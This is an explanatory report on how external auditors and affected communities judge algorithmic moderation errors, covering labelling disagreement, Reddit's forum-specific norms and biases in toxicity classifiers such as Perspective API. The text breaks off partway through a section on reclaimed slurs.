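# External Auditors and Affected Communities as Judges of Algorithmic Error

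## What an algorithmic error is and who can audit for it

Companies and governments use algorithms to make or help make many decisions about people, such as which comments a website takes down, which benefit claims a caseworker investigates and which job applications a recruiter reads first. Some of those decisions are wrong, and two groups outside the organisation have a claim to judge which ones. External technical auditors are specialists who test a system with data, code or statistics. Affected communities are the people whose posts, income, benefits or opportunities the system's outputs change. The two groups often disagree about the same system, and much of their disagreement comes from what they mean by "error".

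An error is a mismatch between a system's output and a reference label, which is somebody's judgment of what the output should have been. In comment moderation, for example, a person labels each comment "abusive" or "fine", and an engineer counts how often the system's output differs from the label. Every error rate therefore depends on the judgment of whoever supplied the labels, even when the rate is published without their names.

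### One filter, two error rates

Suppose a forum's filter removes 100 comments. A panel of outside annotators reads them and judges that 90 deserved removal, so by its labels 10% of the removals were wrong. A panel drawn from the community that wrote the comments reads the same 100 and judges that 60 deserved removal, which raises the figure to 40%. The filter's error rate therefore depends on whose labels count as correct.

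The wrong removals are false positives, comments the filter flagged but should not have. A false negative is a comment that stayed up but should have come down. The example so far doesn't show how many false negatives there were, because neither panel read the other 900 comments. Suppose the outside annotators now read those too and find 30 that should have come down. By their labels, 120 comments deserved removal and the filter missed 30, a false negative rate of 25%. The remaining 880 deserved to stay and the filter removed 10, a false positive rate of 1.1%. The same ten comments can therefore be reported as "10% of removals were wrong" or as "a false positive rate of 1.1%".

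Published error rates have the same ambiguity. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, reports its "precision", the share of the content it acted on that broke its rules. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts precision at about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026, so roughly 9% and 8% of its actions were mistakes. In its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), Meta said it had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of everything people produced in that quarter. These figures are compatible because precision is measured against only the content Meta acted on, while the 0.1% is measured against all content, of which Meta removed less than 1%.

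Both figures also rest on labels that Meta commissioned. According to Meta's *Precision* (2025), reviewers label a sample of the content the company acted on under Meta's policies. Sometimes two people check an item and a third breaks the tie. This is a sensible way to measure how consistently Meta applies its rules, but the 9% doesn't count decisions that correctly applied a rule the user thinks is wrong.

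Labels can also change without any change in the content. In Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the measured prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta attributed the increase to improvements in reviewers' training and workflows, which affected how they labelled the samples.

The labeller is increasingly a model itself. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the image-sharing site Pinterest estimates each day what share of views goes to rule-breaking content. A large language model labels the content, following a prompt that policy specialists have reviewed. The company then checks the model against a "gold set" that policy specialists labelled by hand, so the final reference is still a specialist's judgment.

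They show with arithmetic how a tiny error rate can mislead. Suppose 1 in 1,000 of a million items breaks a rule, and a labelling model wrongly flags just 0.1% of the innocent ones. It will flag 999 innocent items and at most 1,000 real violations, so about half of its detections are wrong. Pinterest's specialists typically find that such false positives are close to the policy line. The company still counts them as errors because it wants the metric to follow the written policy strictly, but a person upset by one of these pictures might well think the model was right to flag it. Meta says in The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* that its language models make 13% fewer errors than humans when they enforce its policies, but that figure also depends on whose labels are used.

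### When the labellers disagree

Most datasets settle disagreement between annotators by majority vote and then show only the winning label. In *What Majority Labels Hide*, Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026) kept the individual votes. They had three native speakers of the relevant dialect label each of 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic for sexism. Under majority labels, a model that agrees with the outvoted annotator is counted as wrong. The models in the study made more errors on comments on which the annotators disagreed.

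The study also found that models with similar scores can make opposite errors. The general-purpose language model GPT-5.6 Terra and a set of smaller models trained on the labels had fairly close Macro-F1 scores, a measure that gives the sexist and non-sexist categories equal weight. But GPT-5.6 Terra flagged too much, including religious advice on modesty, while the smaller models missed sexism that was implicit or that told women how to behave. A moderator choosing between them on the score alone would not know whether to expect false positives or false negatives.

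Before trusting a set of labels, researchers usually measure how far the annotators agree. The plain percentage is a poor guide, since people agree some of the time by luck. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 when judges agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than chance would predict. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) works through a case in which two judges, Meg and Owen, each give one of two answers (call them yes and no) on ten items. They match on six, but 14 of their 20 answers are "no", and two people who mostly say no will often agree by chance. Two answers drawn at random from the 20 would differ about 44% of the time, while Meg and Owen differed 40% of the time. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.400/0.442, or 0.095, which is barely better than chance.

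Alpha measures consistency, not correctness. In the forum example, suppose each panel was unanimous on every comment, so that alpha within each panel is 1, and the outsiders approved every removal the community approved. The panels then differ on 30 of the 100 removals, and alpha between them is only about 0.20 if each panel counts as a single judge. A researcher who pooled all the annotators would see alpha fall well below 1 and might blame careless work, even though both groups were careful and disagreed because they applied different standards.

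### Mistakes of fact and mistakes of norm

Some disputes about a label end when better evidence turns up. If a system flags a benefit claimant as secretly employed, payroll records can show whether the claimant had a job. *Problematic Machine Behavior* (Bandy, 2021), a review of 62 published audits, includes mistakes of fact like a wrongly classified employment status and political news mislabelled as sport among its examples of what it calls misjudgement.

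A mistake of norm concerns what ought to count, such as whether someone should lose their benefit over a week of casual work, or whether religious advice on modesty is sexist. The same comment may break the rules of one online forum but not those of another. Evidence can change minds on such questions but cannot settle them, because people will still disagree when all of it is in. In practice, a decision under some procedure, such as a vote or a court ruling, ends the dispute, though the losing side may still think the decision was wrong.

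Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, put a related distinction into statistical form. In their basic model every item has one true label, and an annotator's answer is that truth plus error:

answer = truth + item difficulty + annotator tendency + passing noise

If someone agrees one day that Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth is and denies it the next, the inconsistency is passing noise. For value-laden tasks such as detecting hate speech, Chew and colleagues let the truth itself vary from one annotator to another, so a steady difference between two annotators, which the basic model treats as error, may not be an error. They also offer a way to test which model suits a given set of labels. The test is useful for diagnosis, but a moderator who learns that a task has several truths still has to pick one to enforce.

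One possible way around the problem is to ask annotators only for facts and then apply a rule to their answers. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Judging facts, judging norms*. They invented a simple rule for each of four settings (a dress code, school meals, dogs in apartment buildings, forum comments), and each rule prohibited three features. Some participants said whether each feature was present, without seeing the rule, and the researchers inferred a violation if any feature was. Others saw the rule and said whether the item broke it. Each setting had 2,000 items, and 20 people judged every item in each condition.

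The two procedures should logically give the same result, but in all four settings, people asked whether the rule was broken found fewer violations. The average gap was under 8 percentage points for clothes and comments, and 15 to 20 points for meals and dogs. Models trained on the factual labels therefore flagged too much, and they lost about as much accuracy as if the researchers had thrown away half or more of the training data. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when finding a violation could hurt someone. The rules were fictional and all the participants came from one online marketplace for paid tasks, so the size of the gap may not carry over to a real moderation team. Still, the reference label changed when the researchers changed only the question and did not replace outsiders with insiders.

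The experiment also shows that fact and norm are hard to separate in practice. People can disagree about whether a skirt is short, even though the question looks factual. Many real labels combine the two. Whether a comment contains a particular word is a question of fact, and whether the writer was quoting it usually is too, but whether quoting excuses the word depends on a norm.

### Who can audit

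An audit is a systematic test of a deployed system against a stated standard, with a report to someone who can act on the findings. Diakopoulos (2026) notes in *Auditing AI Behavior* that the standard may come from a regulation, a standards body, a set of ethical principles or some other social norm. Auditors vary considerably in what they can see and whom they answer to.

The company's own staff can see the most. In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020) argue for audits by employees, who can inspect training data and intermediate models that companies often protect as trade secrets, and can do so before launch, when the system has not yet harmed anyone. In their scheme, employees judge the system against the company's own declared principles and report mainly to colleagues. Diakopoulos is less enthusiastic, and would call a product team's check of its own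 product an "evaluation" rather than an audit.

A firm that the company hires is an invited external technical auditor. Its contract can give it access that uninvited auditors lack, but the company usually pays for the audit and agrees to its scope.

Uninvited outsiders, mostly academics and journalists, audit without a contract or a client. They generally work from a system's inputs and outputs. Danaé Metaxa, a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, described the method to Scheffler (2026), in *Opening AI's black box*, as probing a system and measuring its outputs "without direct access to the internals". An auditor might scrape results in bulk or write "sock puppet" programs that pose as users. Testing inputs and outputs can be enough to find large errors. In one study that Bandy reviews, Joy Buolamwini tested commercial face-analysis systems and found that one, Face++, had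 an error rate of 0.8% for lighter-skinned men and 34.5% for darker-skinned women.

In a community audit, community members choose the questions and judge the outputs, with or without technical help. This requires more of them than the "crowdsourcing" on Bandy's list of audit methods, in which researchers hire users to test an algorithm and collect the data. Bandy also excluded nine studies of how people experience or perceive an algorithm because they studied human rather than machine behaviour. That is reasonable for a review of machine behaviour, but it leaves out much of what communities can report. Diakopoulos defines auditing more broadly and includes qualitative analysis of users' experiences among its methods.

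### Who counts as affected

"Affected" covers more people than "user". A person whose comment disappears is a user, but a job applicant ranked by an algorithm, or a claimant scored by one, may never see the system or know that it exists. Workers are affected when software allocates their shifts or calculates their pay. So are bystanders, such as someone targeted by an abusive post on a site where they have no account.

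These people can want opposite things from the same filter. A false positive harms the person who wrote the comment, while a false negative harms the person it was aimed at, who may belong to the same community. Somebody also has to define who belongs to that community. Bazaid and Zubiaga at first recruited annotators by country of residence alone, but found that some labelled very differently from the rest. They then required nationality, birthplace and residence all to match, because they reasonably wanted people raised in the culture they were judging. But this rule excluded migrants who read and write in those comment sections every day, and including them might have changed the reference labels.

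### Standards, findings and consequences

Authority over algorithmic errors has three parts, which different people can hold. The first is setting the standard, which means deciding what the correct output would have been, either by writing a rule or by choosing whose labels serve as the reference. The second is finding errors by comparing outputs with that standard, which requires access to the outputs and often some statistics. The third is deciding how to respond, such as by restoring a removed comment, paying a claimant, retraining the model or switching it off.

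Meta exercises all three powers when it measures its own precision. An academic who scrapes a website can choose a standard and find errors by it, but cannot restore posts. Diakopoulos argues that audits produce information, and that accountability depends on whether others understand and use it. A community can be in a weaker position still. It may have a clear view of what the standard should be, but no access to the records that would show how often the system departs from it and no say over the remedy. In the forum example, even if the community panel persuaded everyone that 40 of the 100 removals were wrong, those comments would stay down until whoever runs the forum restored them.

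## Reddit: the same comment can be an error in one forum and not in another

Reddit is a discussion website made up of many thousands of forums called subreddits, whose names begin with "r/". Volunteer moderators run each one. According to Reddit's *AB 587 Terms of Service Report (H1 2024)*, they write and enforce their forum's rules and take most of the site's moderation actions without the company's involvement. The same few people in a subreddit therefore set the standard, find the errors and decide what to do about them. Reddit's employees also enforce a sitewide Content Policy.

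Moderators can't read everything, so many use AutoModerator, a bot that removes or flags comments containing words the moderators choose. Other members can report a comment, or vote it up or down to change how prominently it appears, but they can't remove it.

Most subreddits accept a comment that only says "thank you so much for sharing this", but in some, moderators delete it as clutter. A filter that removed the comment everywhere would be making an error in every subreddit except those.

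### A hundred classifiers

Much of what moderators enforce isn't written down. In *The Internet's Hidden Rules*, Chandrasekharan, Samory and colleagues (2018) tried to infer these standards from the comments that moderators removed. They saved public comments as they appeared between May 2016 and March 2017, then checked a day later which ones moderators had taken down, which gave them about 4.6 million removed comments. They discarded AutoModerator's notices. They also discarded about a million replies to removed comments, because moderators often delete a whole thread along with the comment that started it. They then kept only the English-language forums with at least 5,000 removals, which left 2.8 million comments from 100 subreddits.

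Next they trained a separate classifier for each subreddit, using only comments from that forum, half of them removed and half left up. Then they ran all 2.8 million removed comments through all 100 classifiers. This produced a table with a row for each subreddit and a column for each comment. Each cell holds a yes-or-no prediction of whether that subreddit's moderators would have removed the comment if somebody had posted it there.

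Counting the yeses in a column shows how widely forums share an objection. The researchers sorted the norms they found into three kinds:

- Macro norms hold almost everywhere. They come from comments that at least 96 of the 100 classifiers would remove. There are eight, including norms against racist or homophobic hate speech, personal attacks, pornographic links and criticism of moderators.
- Meso norms hold within a group of forums. The researchers grouped subreddits whose classifiers made similar predictions, and found 21 norms in six groups of between 3 and 43 forums. One group, which includes r/science and r/AskHistorians, removes jokes.
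- Micro norms belong to a single forum. Four subreddits resembled no others, and they yielded 15 norms. For example, r/askscience removes theories based on high-school science.

To identify norms, the researchers used software to sort each group's comments into topics. Three annotators then read ten comments from each topic and named the norm those comments broke. They failed to name one for 32 of the 100 topics, and suggest that one reason was their lack of background knowledge as outsiders.

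The cells are predictions, not records of what any moderator did. The classifiers were far from perfect even on their own forums, averaging an F1 score (which combines precision with the share of removals caught) of 71.4%. They were given the comment but not the conversation around it, and couldn't learn a norm that nobody broke during those ten months. A single cell is therefore weak evidence, but agreement among 96 classifiers is much stronger. *Hybrid Approaches to Detect Comments Violating Macro Norms on Reddit* (Chandrasekharan and Gilbert, 2019) gives the cut-off as 85 forums and lists essentially the same eight norms, so the exact cut-off probably matters little.

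The absence of a norm is harder to interpret. A norm against hostility towards Muslims and immigrants showed up only at the meso level, in a group of three picture and video forums, and Chandrasekharan and colleagues conclude that most of Reddit doesn't treat such hostility as a violation. That seems too strong. They found meso norms by looking for comments that one group would remove and other forums mostly wouldn't. If 70 forums shared an objection, it would be too common to stand out in one group but not common enough to count as a macro norm, so the method could miss it.

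### Same rule, different tolerance

Two forums can have the same written rule and enforce it differently. Kim, Beniwal and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding the Rule Book*, looked for the hidden criteria behind such differences in the same collection of removals. They trained a separate model for each forum, splitting each comment at random into two pieces and having the model predict from the pieces' combined scores whether the comment was removed. A model trained this way can score a short phrase by itself, from 0 to 1, for how strongly it points to removal, so the researchers could compare the same phrase across forums.

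Scores for the same phrase differed widely between forums. "Holy shit" scored 0.51 in r/politics and 0.84 in r/history. "Tesla" scored 0.36 in r/politics and 0.84 in r/Games, a video-game forum. Many forums ban off-topic posts, but r/Games seems to enforce the ban unusually strictly, since even "San Francisco" and "Utah" scored high there. Its moderators also often removed criticism of game companies, though neither a "be civil" rule nor a ban on low-quality comments obviously covers it.

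Civility rules varied too. Kim and colleagues grouped phrases that forums treated alike and found nine kinds of personal attack. Direct insults to someone's intelligence averaged 0.84 across forums, while intrusive personal advice averaged 0.57. Such advice scored much lower in one forum than that forum's treatment of other attacks would suggest. They think this probably happens in advice forums, where people go to ask what they should do.

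Half the comments in the training data had been removed, whereas moderators typically remove about 5% of what people post, so these scores aren't removal rates. They are better for comparing forums than for estimating what will happen to a given comment.

### Can a language model apply local rules?

Written rules have so far not been enough for a language model to judge comments as a forum's moderators do. If they were, a company could respect local standards without needing a local person to judge each comment. Kim and colleagues gave ChatGPT either a subreddit's name or its official rules, and asked which comments moderators had removed. It averaged an F1 of 0.70 with the name and 0.68 with the rules. A much smaller model trained on each forum's past removals scored 0.81. The rules helped in some unusual forums, raising ChatGPT's score in r/Games from 0.57 to 0.70, but the small model reached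 0.85 there.

*PluRule*, by Kachwala, Truong and colleagues, is a harder test that covers far more forums, with 13,371 rule violations from 1,989 subreddits in nine languages. A model has to identify which of the forum's rules a comment broke, if any. Each violation is paired with a comment from the same discussion that broke no rules, so a program that always answers "no rules broken" scores 50%. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (Mazzoni and Failla, 2026) reproduces results in which OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 55.0% from the comment alone and 57.7% with the most helpful context. Working from the comment alone, it also wrongly flagged 31% of the comments that broke no rules. If that rate held in a forum where one comment in twenty breaks a rule, the model would wrongly flag about 290 of every 1,000 comments. Newer models may do better.

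Mazzoni and Failla tested whether past decisions help Jev, a model that picks from a list of answers instead of writing text. With only the written rules, Jev scored 48.4%, worse than the program that never finds a violation. Adding the five most similar past decisions from the same forum raised its score to 53.6%. In six forums with many past decisions, the score rose from 52.7% to 65.1%. A second model, Laya, gained little in the first test and got slightly worse in the second. Mazzoni and Failla also point out that past decisions can pass on a forum's inconsistency and bias.

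Much of the skill of applying forum rules also seems to carry over between forums. In *Asking for It*, Samory and Pamfile (2026) trained models on rules together with moderation decisions from Reddit and Lemmy, a similar network of forums. The models worked well on communities and rules absent from their training data. A model trained on how moderators elsewhere apply rules may therefore be able to help a new forum that lacks years of its own decisions.

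In August 2026 Reddit announced Rules Hub, which uses language models to enforce a forum's rules. Social Media Today quotes the company as saying that moderators choose which rules to automate and what happens when a comment triggers one. Android Authority (2026) reports that they can also test a rule on older posts before switching it on. This lets them look for errors by their own standard before any comments are removed. Android Authority also reports that Reddit had tried the system with moderators from more than 700 communities but didn't consider it ready to replace existing tools in larger or more complicated ones.

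### One threshold, two forums

Suppose a company instead runs one toxicity classifier, a model that scores how abusive a text is likely to be, on two forums. Each forum has 1,000 comments, of which 30 score above 0.9, 50 between 0.8 and 0.9, 120 between 0.5 and 0.8, and 800 lower. The strict forum's moderators want to remove all 200 comments above 0.5, while the permissive forum's moderators want to remove only the 30 above 0.9.

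With a sitewide threshold of 0.8, the filter removes 80 comments from each forum. The strict forum gets 120 false negatives and the permissive forum gets 50 false positives, 170 errors in all. Moving the threshold doesn't reduce the total:

| Sitewide threshold | Errors in the strict forum | Errors in the permissive forum | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 170 false positives | 170 |
| 0.8 | 120 false negatives | 50 false positives | 170 |
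| 0.9 | 170 false negatives | 0 | 170 |

The total stays the same because the forums disagree about every comment between 0.5 and 0.9, so keeping or removing such a comment is always an error in one of them. A pooled error rate would hide the difference between them. At a threshold of 0.8, 31% of all removals are wrong, but 0% are wrong in the strict forum and 63% in the permissive one.

Giving each forum its own threshold would eliminate all 170 errors, and Kim and colleagues favour adjusting for local tolerance in roughly this way. Separate thresholds work here only because both forums rank the comments in the same order. No toxicity threshold will catch a joke in r/AskHistorians or a thank-you in r/AskReddit, because neither is toxic.

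### Moderators are not the members

There is good evidence that norms differ between forums, but it doesn't follow that each forum should judge its own errors. One reason is that the evidence comes from comment removals, which reflect moderators' decisions, and other members may want something else.

Moderators' clearest conflict of interest is over criticism of themselves, which nearly every forum in the 2018 study would remove. Some of it is abuse, but Chandrasekharan and colleagues say most of it comes from members unhappy with moderators' decisions, and they call the norm of removing it problematic. Kim and colleagues had language models write 50 harmless comments containing the word "mod", and 16 of their 60 classifiers flagged every one. In 16% of subreddits, moderators had removed more than 90% of the comments in the data that mentioned "mod". Half of that data consisted of removed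 comments, so the real rate is lower. For a forum that removes 5% of all comments, 90% in the data corresponds to about 32% in practice, which is still more than six times the forum's usual rate.

Moderators also overrule one another and their own bots. In *The Gray Area*, Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026) studied five years of public logs from 24 subreddits, mostly political or controversial ones. They report that moderators disputed one case in seven, but this figure is based on the share of actions that belonged to disputed cases (13.5%). Since a dispute takes at least two actions, no more than about 8% of comments can have been disputed. In 87% of disputes, a bot acted first and a human made the final decision, usually to restore the comment. One bot removed a comment containing "entrenched" because its filter for transgender topics matched the letters "tren". Disputes between humans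 probably reveal more about norms, and language models did worse on those. The best model scored 0.61 on cases that human moderators handled without dispute and about 0.51 on cases they disputed among themselves.

Votes come closer to members' own views. For *VASTU* (2026), Goyal, Zhan and colleagues gathered 75,000 comments from 15 subreddits and tested whether models could pick out the ones that members had voted into the top 5%. With basic prompts, language models missed more than 80% of them, often because they overlooked in-jokes, casual humour and personal experience. Choosing the least toxic comments did slightly worse than guessing, so members clearly value something other than the absence of abuse. But the dataset leaves out removed comments, so it can't show how often moderators delete what members would have liked. Votes also reflect only the majority's view, and members disagree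 with one another just as people within an identity group do.

Members who dislike a forum's moderators can leave, and some evidence suggests that they can find similar forums with different rules. Van Koevering, Liu and Kleinberg (2026), in *The Bureaucratization of the Internet*, traced the rules of 2,281 subreddits from 2011 to 2023 and found that forums with many users in common tended to adopt different rules. But they also found that rules spread through moderators who run several forums, and that new forums increasingly start with a ready-made rulebook. Some "local" rules may therefore be habits that a moderator brought from elsewhere. Members who leave a large forum also lose its audience.

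A University of Washington team studied what members of more than 5,000 communities say about how their forums are run (Allen School, 2025). Members spoke most positively where there were rules about who can take part, how to format and tag posts, and commercial activity. This is a correlation, and if moderators delete complaints about themselves, the remaining comments may overstate members' satisfaction.

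### Forums with abusive norms

In some forums, members and moderators agree on norms that are abusive. In *Incels on Reddit* (2021), Gillett and Suzor describe the site's long history of hosting communities that encouraged white supremacy, disparagement of minorities and violence against women. The 100 subreddits in the 2018 study included r/Incels, and the study treated removals by that forum's moderators as evidence of norms, just as it did removals by moderators of r/science. By such a forum's own labels, leaving up a misogynistic comment is not an error. The comment affects the women it is about, but most of them aren't members and have no vote there.

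The usual reply is that forums should judge comments by their own norms, subject to minimum rules that apply to every forum. Reddit's Content Policy is meant to provide such rules, and Reddit bans forums that keep violating its policies. The law also applies, so a link to an illegal live stream is still illegal in a forum that welcomes it. These minimum rules leave most local norms alone. When r/AskHistorians deletes a joke, the user can post it elsewhere and nobody outside the forum is worse off, so outsiders have little reason to overrule the moderators. Moderators have a much weaker claim to judge comments that harm outsiders or complain about the moderators themselves.

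Counting how many forums share a rule can't settle the minimum standard for all forums, because agreement among 96 forums supports a ban on criticising moderators as much as it supports a ban on racist abuse. Harm to people who had no say in the local rules is a better reason for a minimum standard. In practice Reddit's management sets that standard, and Gillett and Suzor note that critics have accused the company of failing to enforce it.

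Outsiders can check how well moderators enforce shared norms. Park, Seering and Bernstein (2022), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Anti-Social Behavior in Online Communities*, audited 97 of the same subreddits against the eight macro norms. Classifiers flagged almost every possible violation, and people then checked a sample. By this standard, moderators had removed only about one in twenty violating comments in 2016 and one in ten in 2020. This is evidence of a serious gap in enforcement that moderators' own removals could not have revealed.

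But the auditors took their standard from moderators' past behaviour, including the norm against criticising moderators. One of their examples of a violation is a comment telling a forum's moderators, with an expletive, to wake up. They also acknowledge that some subreddits deliberately allow vulgar or sexual comments that the macro norms forbid. They count such a comment as a missed violation even if the moderators saw it and chose to leave it up. An auditor would have to ask the forum what it meant to allow to distinguish those choices from neglect.

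## Toxicity classifiers: labels from inside and outside the targeted group

Reddit's moderators create a label whenever they remove a comment. For many commercial filters, a company instead pays strangers to rate comments, then trains a toxicity classifier on their ratings.

The best-known toxicity classifier is Perspective API, which Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched in 2017. A website sends it a comment and gets back a score between 0 and 1. The service is free, and at its peak it handled 500 million requests a day from customers that included the New York Times. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) identifies 241 papers that use or study it. Perspective is still running in early December 2026, but according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, it will close after 31 December, and the company won't directly help customers move to another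 tool.

### From crowd labels to a score

To build a toxicity classifier, a company collects comments and pays several people to label each one. It usually merges their answers by majority vote, then trains a model to predict the merged label from the text. The model can then score unlabelled comments. Whoever uses the scores picks a threshold, such as 0.7, and treats every comment above it as toxic.

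Jigsaw publicly defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and also likely to make people leave a discussion. Hartmann and colleagues point out that Jigsaw's instructions let annotators label a comment toxic if it met only one of these two conditions. Affectionate swearing between friends could therefore count as toxic in the training data even if it drove nobody away.

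The score is also easy to misread. Jigsaw normalised it on a dataset in which half the comments were toxic, and few real forums are like that. Suppose 90% of the comments scoring 0.9 in such a dataset are toxic. In a forum where 5% of all comments are toxic, only about 32% of the comments with that score would be toxic.

Jigsaw never documented who its annotators were. An outside auditor can show that Perspective treats a dialect unfairly, but can't establish whether the cause was the choice of annotators, their instructions or the comments they saw. Jigsaw also retrained Perspective without letting users stay on a fixed version. When researchers rescored a standard set of texts with a later version, the number above the toxicity threshold fell by 49%.

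Perspective's scores have also become reference labels. Developers of language models used them to remove text rated toxic from training data, and researchers used them to grade finished models. A model that repeats Perspective's mistakes does well in such a test because the test counts those mistakes as correct.

Some of these labels will remain in use after the service closes, because Detoxify, the most used open alternative, was trained on data that Jigsaw released for public competitions. Newer models such as Llama Guard take a written policy as input along with the comment. Each website can therefore supply its own definition of what to flag, and whoever writes the policy sets the standard.

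### Dialect and identity

Biased labels can produce a racially biased classifier. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, found that markers of African American English, a dialect many Black Americans speak, correlated with higher toxicity ratings in several widely used datasets. Models trained on those datasets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in the dialect or its author identified as African American. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained classifiers on five Twitter datasets and found racial bias in all of them.

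To reduce this bias, Sap and colleagues also tried telling annotators that a tweet was in African American English, which made them significantly less likely to call it offensive. This suggests that part of the bias came from ignorance of the dialect, a mistake of fact, rather than from a considered view about what is offensive.

Perspective both misses abuse and flags harmless text. In one test that Hartmann and colleagues cite, it scored an abusive Hindi word 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97. In Jigsaw's early tests, it rated "I am a gay man" toxic merely because the sentence named an identity. Jigsaw published that failure and ran a public competition to fix it.

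*Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (Kumar, Kelley and colleagues, 2021) measured how much ordinary people differ in their ratings of online comments. The researchers recruited 17,280 people in the United States to rate comments from Twitter, Reddit and the message board 4chan. Five people rated each of 107,620 comments, and they gave identical ratings to only 15%. People would probably disagree less about a random day's comments, because the researchers included extra comments of the kinds that had divided people in a pilot.

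Holding other traits constant, the odds that an LGBTQ+ person rated a comment toxic were 1.64 times those of other people. If an otherwise similar person flagged 30% of comments, an LGBTQ+ person would flag 41%. The odds were 1.48 times as high for people who had been targets of toxic content, but only 1.13 times as high for members of racial or ethnic minorities. The largest difference was for religion, with odds 1.84 times as high for people who considered it very important as for those who considered it unimportant.

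Kumar and colleagues also adjusted existing classifiers' thresholds. Setting a separate threshold for each person improved accuracy by 86% on average, compared with 22% for setting one for each demographic group. This suggests that much of the disagreement is between members of the same group.

### Missed harm and amplified harm

The 2021 survey asked people about comments in general, whereas *ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025) compared how people inside and outside a group judge posts about that group. It covered eight groups: Asian, Black, Jewish, Latino, Mexican and Muslim people, LGBTQ+ people, and women. The researchers recruited 828 annotators in the United States. For each of 6,822 posts, three in-group and three out-group annotators rated how toxic the post would be to the group it was about, on a scale from 1 to 5. A score above 3 counted as toxic.

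All the posts are machine-written. Of these, 2,520 are statements from ToxiGen, a collection of text about minorities. The other 4,302 put the same statements in hostile or harmless Reddit-style conversations generated by the language model GPT-4o. The dataset is therefore better for comparing annotators than for estimating how often they would disagree on a real website.

The in-group and out-group disagreed on 27.5% of the posts. Suvarna and colleagues use the in-group's judgment as the reference label and divide the disagreements into missed harm, which only the in-group sees, and amplified harm, which only the out-group sees.

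By this standard, outsiders erred both ways. They amplified harm more often than they missed it in posts about Black people, LGBTQ+ people, women and Jewish people, but missed it more often in posts about Asians. The two errors were more evenly balanced in posts about Latino, Mexican and Muslim people. No single adjustment to outsiders' ratings would correct both errors. For example, a higher threshold would reduce amplified harm in posts about women but increase missed harm in posts about Asians.

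Showing annotators a conversation around the statement didn't reliably help either. It narrowed the gap between insiders and outsiders on posts about Asian and Black people but widened it on posts about the other six groups, mainly because outsiders missed more harm.

Some of the 27.5% would have occurred even if insiders and outsiders had the same views, because each side had only three people per post. Suppose 30% of a community would call a certain post toxic. Two panels of three from that community, each deciding by majority, would disagree 34% of the time. Chance can't easily explain the whole pattern, though, because the two sides' ratings also differed significantly overall, in a direction that depended on which group the post was about. The evidence was weaker for posts about Latino and Mexican people.

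In the 2021 survey, LGBTQ+ people flagged more comments than others did, but in ModelCitizens, outsiders rated posts about LGBTQ+ people as more toxic than LGBTQ+ annotators did. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the survey used a mixture of comments and asked for people's own reactions, whereas ModelCitizens asked outsiders to estimate what would be toxic to somebody else. Annotators from the same group can be stricter than outsiders on one task and more lenient on another.

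### How systems compare with in-group labels

Suvarna and colleagues then tested ten existing systems and two models of their own on 669 posts they had kept out of the training data. They again treated the in-group's label as correct.

| System | Accuracy against in-group labels |
|---|---|
| Perspective API | 58.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58.7% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 63.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64.3% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 65.8% |
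| GPT-4o | 67.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 68.7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 69.2% |
| o4-mini | 69.7% |
| GemmaCitizen (the researchers' own) | 74.7% |
| LlamaCitizen (the researchers' own) | 75.2% |

These are poor results. About 40% of the posts in the dataset are toxic, so a program that never flagged anything would be right about 60% of the time, slightly more often than Perspective. Perspective missed most of the toxic posts, so its F1 score was only 20.6 out of 100. OpenAI's moderation tool also missed most of them, and its F1 score was 32.2. All ten existing systems date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

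Suvarna and colleagues suggest that such systems match in-group labels badly because they were trained on outsiders' labels. That doesn't fit Perspective's results very well, since outsiders in this study flagged more posts than insiders did, while Perspective flagged far fewer. The kind of post is a more likely explanation, because ToxiGen focuses on implicit hate, which Hartmann and colleagues say Perspective systematically misses. The researchers also counted a post as flagged only if Perspective scored it above 0.7, and a lower threshold would have caught more.

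LlamaCitizen is a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained on the in-group's labels. To find out how much the source of the labels mattered, the researchers trained the same model on other labels and tested each version against the in-group's labels. Accuracy was 75.2% with in-group labels, 74.9% with a majority vote of both groups, and 72.3% with out-group labels. The first two figures differ by about two posts out of 669. Without any of this training the model scored 64.3%, so most of the improvement came from training on similar posts, regardless of who had labelled them.

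### When insiders disagree

Suvarna and colleagues argue that in-group annotations should be the gold standard for detecting toxicity. A year later, two of them, Christina Chance and Saadia Gabriel, co-wrote *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (Chance, Pattichis and colleagues, 2026), which casts doubt on this view. The study looked at reclaimed slurs, insults that some members of the targeted group have adopted for their own use, often to express solidarity or pride.

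They chose 100 online texts for each of three slurs, which they call the f-word, the n-word and the b-word. Every annotator belonged to a community that the word targets. Six LGBTQ+ people judged the f-word texts, six Black people judged the n-word texts and nine women judged the b-word texts. The annotators answered questions about each text, such as whether the slur was derogatory, whom it was aimed at and whether a moderation system should report the text as hate speech.

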